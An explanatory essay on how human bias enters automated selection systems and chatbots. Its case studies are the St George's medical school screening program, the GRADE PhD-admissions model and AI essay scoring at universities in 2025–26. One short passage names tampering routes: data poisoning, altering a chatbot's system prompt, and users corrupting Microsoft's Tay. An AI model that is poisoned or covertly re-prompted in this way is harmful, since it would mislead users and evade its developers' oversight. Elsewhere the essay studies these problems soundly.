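# How human biases get into AI systems and robots: cases from university admissions, hiring, robotics and chatbots

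## What bias in a machine means and how it gets in

Universities and employers have used computer programs to sort applicants since at least the late 1970s, and people now also encounter AI systems as chatbots and robots. Such a system is biased if its outputs systematically favour or disfavour a group of people or a point of view in a way that its purpose does not justify. The bias usually comes from the people who design the system, the people whose past behaviour it copies, or someone who deliberately corrupts it.

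A tilt in a system's decisions counts as bias only if it is systematic, rather than a single odd rejection, and the system's purpose does not justify it. An eyesight test for pilots rejects people with poor sight far more often than others, but few would object, since pilots need to see well. If an airline used the same test to choose its accountants, the process would be biased. Whether a purpose justifies a tilt is partly a value judgement, so two people can agree on every number in a case and still disagree about whether the system is biased.

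Researchers often use "bias" more broadly. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane applies "algorithmic bias" to any performance that is prejudicial, inaccurate or otherwise unequal along lines such as race or gender. Birhane traces the idea back to early AI and the philosophy of technology. Joseph Weizenbaum, who worked on one of the Bank of America's first computer systems in the early 1950s, argued that computerised banking let large institutions entrench their existing structures.

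### Three senses of the word

In statistics, "bias" means the average gap between an estimate and the true value. If a college forecasts each applicant's first-year marks and every forecast is five points too high, the forecasts are biased in this sense, but the ranking of applicants stays the same and nobody loses a place.

Accurate figures can also lead to an unfair result. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) describes how American life insurers began charging different rates by race in 1881. Prudential and Metropolitan justified penalising African American policyholders by pointing to differences in average mortality. In 1884 Julius Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts, proposed a bill to forbid the practice. Its opponents cited death statistics, while Chappelle and his allies argued from what Black Americans could become once they had equality.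 The bill passed, and similar bills followed in five other states. Insurers made a related case in the 1970s under the name "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk. Ochigame points out that this equated fairness with accurate prediction. Even if a group's average death rate is accurate, whether a healthy member of the group should pay for it is a separate question.

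Another complaint is that a system treats like cases unequally, as when two applicants match in everything that matters and only one gets in. Investigators check for this with a counterfactual test. They change one trait in an application, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes. If it does, that is strong evidence of unequal treatment, because nothing else differed. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the system is fair. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a formal version of the idea, from Kusner and colleagues in 2017, in which a decision is fair if it would stay the same in a hypothetical world where the person's race or gender had been different and all other relevant factors had not. It is hard to decide which factors are relevant. If an investigator changes only the name on an application, the school, address and hobbies may still hint at the applicant's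 original race or gender, so the test measures little beyond the effect of the name.

Unequal outcomes between groups are different from unequal treatment. A college that admits everyone with a mark of 80 or more applies the same rule to everyone, but it may still admit one group at twice the rate of another because the groups went to different schools. Setting a lower pass mark for the group that fares worse can even out the admission rates, but then two applicants with the same mark can get different decisions. American lawyers call unequal treatment "disparate treatment" and unequal outcomes "disparate impact". Several mathematical definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, so some disputes over particular systems are about which definition to use.

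### How a program reaches a decision

An imaginary college wants a computer program to sort its applications. Each application contains an exam mark, a list of subjects and a home district. Each piece of information the program uses as input is called a *feature*.

In a rule-based program, the staff write the rules themselves. They might give two points for a mark of 80 or more and one point for a science subject, and have the computer accept anyone with a total of three points. Anyone who can read the program can find out why it rejected an applicant.

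To build a trained system, the staff instead collect old applications. Each has a *label*, the answer the system must learn to predict, which here is "accepted" or "rejected". The applications and their labels are the *training data*. The computer starts with arbitrary weights for the features. It then repeatedly predicts the labels, measures its mistakes, and adjusts the weights to make fewer. The trained system scores each new applicant and accepts those whose score is above a threshold.

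In the simplest case both programs do the same sum:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The two kinds of system differ in where their weights come from. The distinction isn't always clear, because a programmer can also adjust hand-written weights until they reproduce past decisions, as one did at St George's, a London medical school, in the late 1970s.

Suppose the college's old applications include 200 from people with marks of 80 or more, half from North district and half from South. The selectors accepted 60 of the 100 northerners and 30 of the 100 southerners. Most families in South district belong to an ethnic minority, but the files don't record ethnic origin.

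The selectors accepted 90 of the 200 cases. A system that ignores district does best by predicting "rejected" for everyone, which matches the selectors' decisions 110 times, or 55%. A system that uses district can predict "accepted" for every northerner and "rejected" for every southerner, which matches 60 + 70 = 130 times, or 65%. Training adjusts the system to reduce mistakes, so the system comes to rely on district. District is then a *proxy*, a feature that stands in for another, and the system sorts people largely by ethnic origin even though its data don't record it.

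The system is also harsher on southerners than the selectors were. The selectors accepted them at half the northern rate, but the system accepts none, because it rejects anyone with a 30% chance of acceptance. A college could soften this by admitting applicants at rates proportional to their scores, or by moving the threshold. Neither change would fix the deeper fault, which is that the label records whom the selectors chose, when the college wanted to know who would do well.

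Deleting the district column might not help much if the name of an applicant's school gives the same information. Proxies can be even harder to spot in language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and assess text. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that such models made racist associations about African Americans from dialect alone, in text that never mentioned race.

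### Three routes in

**Design choices** can introduce bias before anyone applies. In the rule-based program, the designers pick the features, the points and the pass mark, and each choice can reflect an assumption about who belongs at the college. In a trained system, the computer sets the weights, but the designers still choose the label, the features, the threshold and the measure of error. Even the measure of error is often not neutral. Suppose 900 of 1,000 past cases come from one group and 100 from another. A system that is right about 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one is right 91.5% of the time overall, and a team that looks only at the overall figure may never notice the 60%. Partly for this reason, Birhane counts the slogan "bias in, bias out", which attributes all bias to data, among the field's myths.

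Bias can enter through **data** at the training step, when the system gets its weights. A group may be missing from the examples or appear mostly in stereotyped roles. The labels may preserve old prejudices, as the invented college's labels do, or the features may measure one group less accurately than another. Cleaning the data can also add bias. Engineers often remove pages that contain words on a blocklist from training text, and Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that such filters removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, including the language that LGBTQI+ communities use to discuss sexual health. The filter is a design choice that changes the data, so the same bias can come from both design and data.

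**Tampering** can happen at any step. An outsider can plant material in the training data to change what a system learns, which engineers call data poisoning. A developer can alter a chatbot after training through its system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see. Users can tamper with a system through ordinary conversation if it keeps learning from them, as Microsoft found with its chatbot Tay in 2016. In a hand-written program, a tamperer need only edit one weight.

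Tampering differs from a bad design choice in intent, because a tamperer wants the bias, while a designer who picks a poor label is trying to find good students. Outsiders can rarely tell the two apart from the outputs alone and need documents, code or testimony. Some scholars think the distinction lets designers off too lightly. Ruha Benjamin argued in 2019 that bias against racial minorities is often an inbuilt feature masked by the language of progress and efficiency, and other critics object that the term "algorithmic bias" makes harm look like an accident. This is a fair warning against assuming innocence, but it is still necessary to find out how a particular bias got in, since a bad label and a doctored prompt need different repairs.

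An older division is still the usual starting point in the field. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into preexisting bias, which has its roots in social institutions and practices; technical bias, which comes from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which arises in the context of use. They sorted by origin, while the three routes describe the way in, so the two schemes overlap without matching:

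- Preexisting bias can travel by design or by data. The college's selectors put theirs into the labels, and a programmer who shared their views could have put the same prejudice straight into the points.
- Technical bias belongs mostly to design choices, such as an error measure that lets a large group drown out a small one.
- Emergent bias can appear with nobody touching the program. If the college starts to take applicants from abroad whose exams use another scale, its old training data no longer fits the people applying. Users who corrupt a chatbot also produce emergent bias, this time by tampering.

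Friedman and Nissenbaum's scheme has no separate category for deliberate corruption. Such a category is useful for chatbots that anyone can talk to and that learn from text anyone can publish.

### Counting outcomes

To find unequal outcomes, investigators begin by counting. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom a process accepts or recommends. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a process accepts 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B:

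selection rate of A = 30 / 100 = 0.30

selection rate of B = 50 / 100 = 0.50

impact ratio of A = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The guidelines are part of the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. Group A falls below this threshold, as it would have needed 40 acceptances to reach it. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group in employment and leave age and disability to other laws, but the same calculation can be applied to any selection process.

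The four-fifths rule is a rough screen. SHRM, the professional body for human-resources staff, describes it in *Avoiding Adverse Impact in Employment Practices* as "not intended as a legal definition". The EEOC took a similar view of AI hiring tools in 2023. It considered the rule a good starting point but did not think compliance with it was enough on its own, according to Byte Back's *EEOC Issues Guidance on Assessing AI Employment Tools Under Title VII* (2023).

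Sample size is one reason for the caution. If the example had only 3 acceptances out of 10 and 5 out of 10, the ratio would still be 0.6, but drawing lots for those eight places among the twenty applicants would produce a gap of two or more acceptances about two times in three. With 80 places and 200 applicants, split evenly between the groups, lots would produce a gap of 20 or more less than one time in a hundred. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a smaller gap may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

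New York City law requires the same calculation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Byte Back explains that the auditor must then compare these rates to get an impact ratio.

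That number does not show what caused the gap. A ratio of 0.6 could come from a program that deducts points for a surname, an exam that accurately reflects unequal schooling, or a recruitment drive that brought in many more applicants from group A, some of them not yet ready. The guidelines make an exception for unusual applicant pools of that last kind. The ratio does not show intent either, because a careless designer and a malicious one can produce the same counts.

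The ratio also does not account for qualifications, so it can make an unfair process look fair or a fair one look unfair. If 70 of the 100 applicants in group A were qualified and only 50 of the 100 in group B, a process that accepted 50 from each would have a perfect ratio of 1.0 while rejecting at least 20 qualified people from group A.

To deal with that gap, the guidelines normally require an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact to validate it, for instance with data showing that scores predict job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

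In June 2026 the US Justice Department announced its opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that they exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and so pushed them to discriminate by race. The department says people who sue must show that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and name an equally effective alternative that would produce less inequality. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change projected to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). However, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce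 it.

The Justice Department's objection has some force against treating a low ratio as proof of wrongdoing, because the ratio doesn't show cause or intent. It has much less force against using the ratio to decide where to look. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues for keeping disparate-impact law and warns that AI screening tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Rejected applicants seldom see the features, labels or weights, so a lopsided count may be their first sign that something is wrong.

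## St George's medical school: a program that copied its selectors

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had 150 places a year and about a dozen applicants for each. Its staff rejected roughly three-quarters of them from the application form alone. About 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so most rejections happened before anyone at the school had met the applicant.

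Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read the application forms, and in the 1970s he began writing a program to do the job. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules that imitated them, and adjusted the rules until the program's results matched theirs. In 1979 the program and the human assessors both graded that year's applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

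In effect, Franglen trained the program by hand. The selectors' past choices served as the labels, so their prejudices could enter through the data, even though a person had to write each rule.

One of those rules concerned race. The national application form, from the Universities Central Council on Admissions (UCCA), did not ask about race, so the school used surname and place of birth to classify applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". The penalty therefore fell on people whose surname or birthplace seemed foreign. This crude method could have classified a Black applicant born in London with an English surname as Caucasian, and a white applicant born abroad as non-Caucasian.

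### One application, two scores

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at St George's, noticed a handwritten number on the application forms of the students he interviewed. He guessed that the number was a score used to decide who got an interview, and he wrote four letters asking the dean, Richard West, how the school selected students. West answered one of the letters but did not address the question.

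In November 1986, as Collier recalled in a blog post more than thirty years later, he passed an open office door and saw a junior administrator, William Evans, entering applications into the program. The screen asked for each applicant's gender and ethnicity. Collier asked Evans to enter the same application first as "male/Caucasian", which scored 19, and then as "female/non Caucasian", which scored 37. A higher score counted against the applicant, and Evans explained that the program would give the first version an interview and reject the second.

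This was a very clean counterfactual test. Race was a separate entry on the screen, so Collier could change it directly, without relying on a name to suggest it, and leave everything else unchanged. The marks and the reference were the same both times, so the entries for race and sex accounted for the whole difference.

The test had one weakness, which is that Collier changed two traits at once. A pair of scores can't show how much each trait contributed, although Evans told him that the program weighed race much more heavily than sex. The official inquiry later put figures on both. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could cost an applicant 15 points and that women lost 3 points on average. Together these equal the gap that Collier saw:

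37 − 19 = 18 = 15 + 3

If the program added its penalties together, the same application would have scored 22 as "female/Caucasian" and 34 as "male/non-Caucasian". Collier does not mention trying either combination, so I am inferring these scores from two separate accounts. The inference is tentative because the 3 points are an average, so the penalty for a particular woman may have been larger or smaller, and because Collier was writing decades after the event. The accounts also disagree about the direction of the scale, though this doesn't change the size of the gap. IEEE Spectrum describes points taken off a score, while Collier describes a score that rose as an applicant's chances fell. I would be surprised if the match were pure chance, but it doesn't prove how the program calculated its scores.

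Franglen came in while Evans and Collier were at the screen. Collier told him the program was illegal and had to stop, and Franglen replied, "It used to be worse". The next day Collier and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at St George's who had long worked with him on race issues, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated breaches of the Race Relations Act. They sent copies to the Equal Opportunities Commission and the dean.

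### Warnings and the official inquiry

Evans had already raised the problem inside the school in 1984. According to a confidential memo that Collier quotes, Evans's manager told him to keep the matter quiet, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and, by Collier's account, saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum reports that staff noticed in a later internal review that the rules used name and birthplace. Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

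The school, however, said that it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point when staff reviewed it (Younge, 1995, *Figure it out*). This is hard to reconcile with the memo and the review, unless "the school" means only its most senior people. The Commission criticised many of the staff for not knowing what was in the program, and those who did know for failing to report the bias.

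The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, 1988). *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reported that the Commission had found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It added that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. IEEE Spectrum also gives 60 but puts the number of applicants at 2,500, so the share is between 2.4% and 3%.

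Those percentages make the harm look small, partly because most applicants would have failed the first screening anyway. If the 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 42 of them would have received offers. Over the four years in which the program did all the screening, the upper limit is 240 lost interviews and about 168 lost offers. The school tried to contact people who might have suffered, and it offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The Commission could have served a formal non-discrimination notice but chose not to.

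St George's scrapped the program. The Commission's recommendations dealt more with people than with software. It said that everyone involved in selection had a responsibility to find out what the program contained, that staff needed training to recognise discrimination, and that no one person should have sole charge of any stage. It also wanted the UCCA form to ask about racial origin, because without that information nobody could calculate a selection rate for each group. UCCA began collecting it in the autumn of 1989.

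Collier says that colleagues ostracised him and told him he had forfeited any chance of becoming a professor. He eventually became one and received a public apology. Burke never became a professor, according to *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine* (Gulliver, 2019). The school gave him an honorary award in 2022 (City St George's, *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych*).

### Why the school's intake looked fair

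Compared with other London medical schools, St George's had one of the better records. About 12% of its students had names that did not sound European, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Only the Royal Free had a higher share, at 14%. The figures came from research that Collier and Burke had published earlier in 1986. According to Gulliver, they took the names of students sitting their final examinations at 11 London schools in 1982, 1983 and 1984, and counted any doubtful name as European.

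Because a British medical degree takes at least five years, students who sat their finals in those years had entered by 1979. Human selectors chose them, so the 12% is not evidence of how the program treated applicants after it took over in 1982.

A group's share of a school's students is also different from the rate at which the school admits applicants from that group. Suppose that 30% of one school's applicants have non-European names and 12% of its students do, while at another school both figures are 5%. The first school has the more diverse student body even though, unlike the second, it admits applicants with non-European names at a lower rate than others. McManus (1998), in *The selection of medical students at British universities in 1996 and 1997*, makes this objection to Collier and Burke's research, which assumed that minority applicants applied to every school in similar proportions.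 The objection is sound, and it also applies to anyone who used the 12% to defend St George's.

Younge gives a further reason why the school did not see a problem. Of its non-Caucasian entrants, 37% got in through clearing, the process that fills vacant places once exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasians. Students admitted this way got their places on their exam grades late in the year, after the biased first screening, so a count of who enrolled missed much of what had happened at the interview stage.

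### What surnames did elsewhere

The Commission's spokesperson said in 1988 that St George's selectors were probably no more discriminatory than selectors elsewhere. A study of people who applied in 1990 supports this suspicion about other schools. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) followed 6,901 applicants and examined offers at all 28 British medical schools. Their main analysis covered the 5,553 who were British nationals.

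Minority applicants had lower grades on average and applied later, which explained part of their lower success. After allowing for such differences, the researchers still found an odds ratio of 1.46, meaning that the odds of acceptance (the number accepted divided by the number rejected) were 1.46 times as high for white applicants. If a white applicant had a 50% chance of a place, a minority applicant with the same record had a chance of roughly 41%.

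The researchers then asked what the selectors were responding to. Their data included each applicant's ethnic origin, surname, birthplace, parents' and grandparents' birthplaces, and the age at which the applicant learned English. Surname predicted acceptance best, with an odds ratio of 1.68 against applicants with non-European surnames (1 means no effect). Once the researchers took surname into account, ethnic origin made no measurable difference (0.99), so a minority applicant with a European surname did about as well as a similar white applicant.

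The gap is hard to explain by white applicants being stronger in motivation or other qualities that the study did not measure. Surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which would not be expected if such qualities were the cause. The disadvantage also varied between schools and was statistically significant at 12 of the 28, although applicants would have brought the same qualities to every school. McManus and colleagues concluded that selectors were using surnames to identify ethnic origin and discriminate by it. They suspected that most of this happened at shortlisting, the stage that Franglen had automated, and recommended removing names from the forms.

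### Did the program add any bias?

Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program introduced no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem* (Buckley, 2016) quotes a newspaper report in which the Commission's spokesperson also said that the program "merely replicated" what the selectors were already doing. This is a convincing account of where the bias came from, because Franglen fitted the rules to his colleagues' choices, and human selectors imposed a similar penalty on the 1990 applicants.

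McManus's figures also suggest that scrapping the program was not enough to even out the results at St George's. In the 1990 round, the odds ratio against applicants with non-European surnames was 1.17, too small to distinguish from chance. For applicants from ethnic minorities it was 1.47 in 1996 and 1.91 in 1997, both statistically significant. The 1996 and 1997 figures use ethnic origin instead of surname and leave out some school grades, so they can't establish a trend, and McManus warns that such a disadvantage does not by itself prove discrimination.

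The overall agreement figure doesn't show whether the program was as biased as the panel. The two differed on 5 to 10% of decisions. With 2,000 applicants, that is 100 to 200 people, more than the 60 who may have lost interviews each year. If most of those disagreements went against women and people with foreign names, the program was harsher on them than the panel was, and if most went in their favour, it was milder. To find out, the school would have had to compare the program's and the panel's 1979 gradings separately for each group.

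The program also applied its penalty to every form, whereas some members of a human panel may have ignored surnames or even objected to colleagues who didn't. It kept applying the selectors' habits of the late 1970s as the applicants changed. McManus and colleagues put the share of medical applicants from ethnic minorities, nationally, at 11.2% in 1981 and 22.9% in 1986, so even an unchanged penalty would have affected more people by 1986. IEEE Spectrum reports that many staff regarded the program as beyond question, which they would have been less likely to think of one another.

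The evidence on women is more puzzling. National studies of applicants in 1981 and 1986 found no discrimination against them, yet the program took 3 points off their scores. St George's selectors may have been unusual in penalizing women, or the penalty at one school may have been too small to show up in national figures. Franglen's rules may also have exaggerated a slight preference for men. We can't tell from the published agreement figure which explanation is right.

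### Why agreement was the wrong test

The school took the 90 to 95% agreement as evidence that the program could replace its selectors. But if the selectors were biased, a program could agree with them 100% of the time only by reproducing their bias, and making it fairer would have lowered the agreement.

The figure was also less impressive than it sounds. The panel rejected about three-quarters of applicants, so a program that rejected everybody would have matched the panel's decisions about 75% of the time.

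The test also could not have distinguished a biased program from a fair one with much confidence. Suppose the school had removed the penalties for race and sex and kept the number of interviews the same. Up to 60 people would have gained an interview and the same number would have lost one, changing at most 120 of 2,000 decisions, or 6%. In the worst case, the fairer program would still have agreed with the panel on 84 to 89% of applicants. An administrator looking only at the totals might have attributed the difference to chance.

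A better test would have been how well the chosen applicants did as medical students and doctors. This is harder to use because a school never sees how the people it rejects would have done. St George's could have partly got round this by looking at students admitted through Clearing, some of whom had presumably failed the first screening. If their later exam results were similar to those of students the program had approved, that would have suggested that the screening was turning away good candidates for no reason.

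### Why the bias could be proved

McManus notes that the discrimination at St George's was "readily proven" because the selection process was written into a program's code. Collier needed only one application and two scores to show it. In their study of 1990 applicants, McManus and colleagues needed thousands of application forms, a long questionnaire and a statistical model to show that selectors were probably reacting to surnames, and critics could still argue about what the model had left out.

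You can test a program with fixed rules by resubmitting the same form with a different name, because it gives the same answer to the same entries every time. Anyone who can read the code can also see how many points it gives each entry. The test doesn't work on a human selector, who will remember the form and probably guess the purpose of the exercise. Selectors may also give an honest but wrong explanation of their choices.

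At St George's, though, everyone with access to that evidence except Evans either did not look at it or did not speak up. Evans's manager told him to keep quiet. Investigators can run the same kind of test on later admissions software trained on past decisions, but that software is unlikely to have a box on the screen marked "non-Caucasian".

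## University admissions software from GRADE to AI essay readers

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used GRADE from 2013 to help review PhD applications. Applications had almost tripled since the early 1990s, and reading every file at least twice would have taken the faculty about 700 hours a year. Austin Waters, a graduate student, and Risto Miikkulainen, a professor, built GRADE so that reviewers could spend most of their time on borderline applicants. It learned its weights from the department's past decisions, whereas at St George's a programmer had adjusted rules by hand until they reproduced the selectors' choices.

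### How GRADE scored an applicant

Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, describe training the system on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each with the label "admitted" or "rejected". They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, as the imaginary college's program did, and converts the sum *s* into a probability:

probability of admission = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a sum of 2 about 88%, and a sum of −2 about 12%. GRADE then ranked the applicant against past and present applicants and turned the rank into a score from 0 to 5, the scale human reviewers used.

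The features included undergraduate grades, scores on the GRE (a standard US exam for graduate applicants) and research area. For recommendation letters, the software counted words, ignoring their order, and compressed the counts into 50 numbers. Words such as "best", "award" and "research" predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection. Waters and Miikkulainen left out the applicant's statement of purpose because it did not improve the predictions. They also had no reliable way to extract publications and awards, so they told reviewers to look for these themselves.

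GRADE judged an applicant's last university in two ways. A survey of the faculty sorted universities into "elite", "good" and "other", and a second feature recorded how often the department had admitted people from that university. Because many universities had sent only a few applicants, the system blended each one's record with a typical rate. Suppose the typical rate counts as ten extra applicants, one of them admitted. A university with no admissions out of ten real applicants and one with five out of ten would then get:

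(1 + 0) / (10 + 10) = 5%

(1 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 30%

The next applicant from the first university starts at a disadvantage, whatever their own record. The earlier decisions are useful evidence if the committee judged those ten applicants well, but if it undervalued them because of where they studied, GRADE repeats the mistake.

In 2013, GRADE sorted 588 applicants into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible admissions and 413 likely rejections. Only the 148 required a full review. For everyone else, a reviewer checked GRADE's score, which took about a fifth as long as a full review, and did a full review only if the score looked wrong.

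Full reviews per applicant fell from 2.06 in 2011 to 0.62 in 2013. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that reviewing took 145 hours instead of 549, a saving of 74%. The 145 hours cover 362 full reviews at 20 minutes each and 362 checks at 4 minutes each, but not another 150 reviews by committee members who ignored the chair's instructions. Those reviews would add about 50 hours and reduce the saving to roughly 64%.

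GRADE matched the committee's decision for 87.1% of applicants. As at St George's, this figure is less impressive than it sounds, since a program that rejected everyone would have matched the committee 84.4% of the time. GRADE was more useful for finding clear rejections, and could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no errors. However, an "error" here only means a disagreement with the committee, and in 2013 the reviewers could see GRADE's scores before deciding.

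### The check on gender and ethnicity

Waters and Miikkulainen also tried giving GRADE each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. The system gave all three a weight of zero, so the researchers concluded that the department admitted people on academic merit.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. GRADE's training minimised the prediction error plus a penalty that grew with the size of the weights, so a weight stayed at zero unless changing it reduced the error by more than it increased the penalty. Of the 427 numbers that described an applicant, 369 got zero weight, including those for graduate-school grades. A trait can get zero weight because the selectors ignored it or because other features carry the same information, as surname did for ethnic origin among the British medical school applicants of 1990.

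The check does provide evidence against a large, direct penalty for being a woman. If the committee had heavily marked down women who had the same grades, universities and letters as men, the model would probably have given gender a weight. But this inference depends on how many of the 1,467 applicants were women, which the paper doesn't report.

A more recent experiment shows how bias can get through without a gender field. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy. They converted the documents into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent a text's content, much as GRADE's 50 numbers represented letters. A model could predict an applicant's gender from the embeddings almost perfectly. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues. Given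 a random man and a random woman, the model still picked out the man about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Next they made the reviewers' scores unfair on purpose. On a scale from 4 to 20, they raised men's scores by an average of *b* points and lowered women's by the same amount, then trained models on the altered scores. To measure the bias, they switched the gender clues in each application and compared the predictions, a counterfactual test on a large scale. Their formula for the men's advantage, with the values they estimated, is:

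advantage = −0.64 + (2 × b × 0.91)

The 0.91 measures how strongly the gender clues affect the model's prediction of whether an applicant is a man. The −0.64 is a slight bias against men that existed before the researchers altered anything, probably because the embeddings missed some relevant information correlated with gender. If *b* is 1, the advantage is about 1.2 points. When *b* was 2.5, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants.

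Isley and colleagues introduced this bias themselves, so their result is not evidence of how the Texas committee behaved, but it shows that a system can learn to disadvantage women from labels and text alone. GRADE's word counts were cruder than modern embeddings and may have carried less information about gender, but nobody published a test of this.

### Why Texas dropped GRADE

On 30 November 2020, Yasmeen Musthafa, a PhD student in plasma physics at the University of California, Irvine, criticised GRADE on Twitter. The next day, Waters and Miikkulainen gave an online talk about GRADE to the University of Maryland's physics department. During the talk, the Texas department tweeted that it had phased out GRADE because it was aware of "the potential to encode bias", according to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020). A university spokesperson later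 gave a different reason, saying the department had stopped using GRADE in early 2020 because changes in data and software had made it hard to maintain.

Both reasons may be true. But the department mentioned bias only after the public criticism began, months after it had stopped using GRADE, so the tweet is weak evidence of why it stopped.

Musthafa told Inside Higher Ed that letters and personal statements exist to help people with weaker grades or from marginalised groups, and that GRADE removed that help. GRADE did ignore the statements, but it used the letters, though only in a crude form. Other critics said the system might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities. They also pointed out that recommenders are more likely to call women "caring" than "trailblazing", so a system that learns from letters could pick up the recommenders' prejudices as well as the committee's.

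Miikkulainen replied that, as far as he could measure, GRADE had not added bias. The university stressed that at least one faculty member evaluated every applicant at each stage. This didn't reassure Steve Rolston, chair of Maryland's physics department, who argued that a reviewer who knows the algorithm has rated someone low will inevitably see the file differently. His objection matters most for the 413 applicants marked as likely rejections, many of whom got one quick check from a reviewer who had already seen the low score.

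The department could have tested Rolston's suspicion by comparing 2012, when GRADE ran alongside the normal process and reviewers couldn't see its output, with 2013, when they could. If reviewers had disagreed with low scores much more often in 2012, that would have suggested the scores influenced them when visible. Neither the paper nor the university's statements report this comparison. They also give no scores or selection rates by gender or ethnicity, and no evidence on whether high-scoring students went on to do better. Manish Raghavan, who was researching algorithmic bias at Cornell, said he was surprised that nobody seemed to have audited the scores by group. The university declined to tell The Register whether applicants knew that an algorithm was screening them.

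### AI readers in 2025 and 2026

Five years later, several universities were openly using AI on applications, and others were doing so quietly. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout*, describes these uses in autumn 2025:

| University | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech | Scores four short essays per applicant | One person also scores each essay, and staff decide whom to admit |
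| University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill | Supplies data about essays and transcripts | Trained readers evaluate every application |
| Caltech | Interviews applicants on video about research they have submitted | Faculty review the interviews |
| Georgia Tech | Reads transfer students' college transcripts | Staff no longer type in each course |
| Stony Brook | Reads transcripts, with essay and letter summaries on trial | Admissions officers consider what the AI highlights |

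Software that reads transcripts can misread a grade, but staff can check its output against the transcript, whereas an essay has no correct score to check against. The University of North Carolina received many complaints after its student newspaper reported in January 2025 that the university was using AI to evaluate applicants' grammar and writing style.

Virginia Tech has said the most about how its system works. Two people used to score each essay, but Virginia Tech (2025) announced that an AI model trained on past applicants' essays and the university's scoring rubric would replace one of them. If the human and AI scores differ by more than 2 points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay. The threshold was 4 points when both readers were human. The university received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025 and expects to save at least 8,000 hours, which is about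 the time needed to read some 230,000 essays at two minutes each.

The university says the AI only confirms human scores and makes no decisions, but it can still affect decisions by influencing which essays get a second reading. Suppose an essay deserves 8 points and a harsh reader gives it 5. An accurate AI gives it 8, and the gap of 3 brings in a second person. An AI that takes off one point for foreign-sounding English gives it 7, so the gap is only 2 and the harsh score stands. If a generous reader had given the essay 10, the biased AI would have triggered a second reading and the accurate one would not. The bias therefore makes a score that is too low less likely to be rechecked and one that is too high more likely to be, even if nobody adds the AI's score to the total.

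The threshold also can't reveal a bias that people and the AI share. If past readers scored a certain kind of essay too low, a model trained on their scores may do the same, and its score may match the current reader's.

According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), a team led by the psychologist Louis Hickman rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness. Neither the FAQs nor the announcement includes results. Applicants would need to know at least how much the AI's scores differ from human scores for each group, and how often each group gets a second reader.

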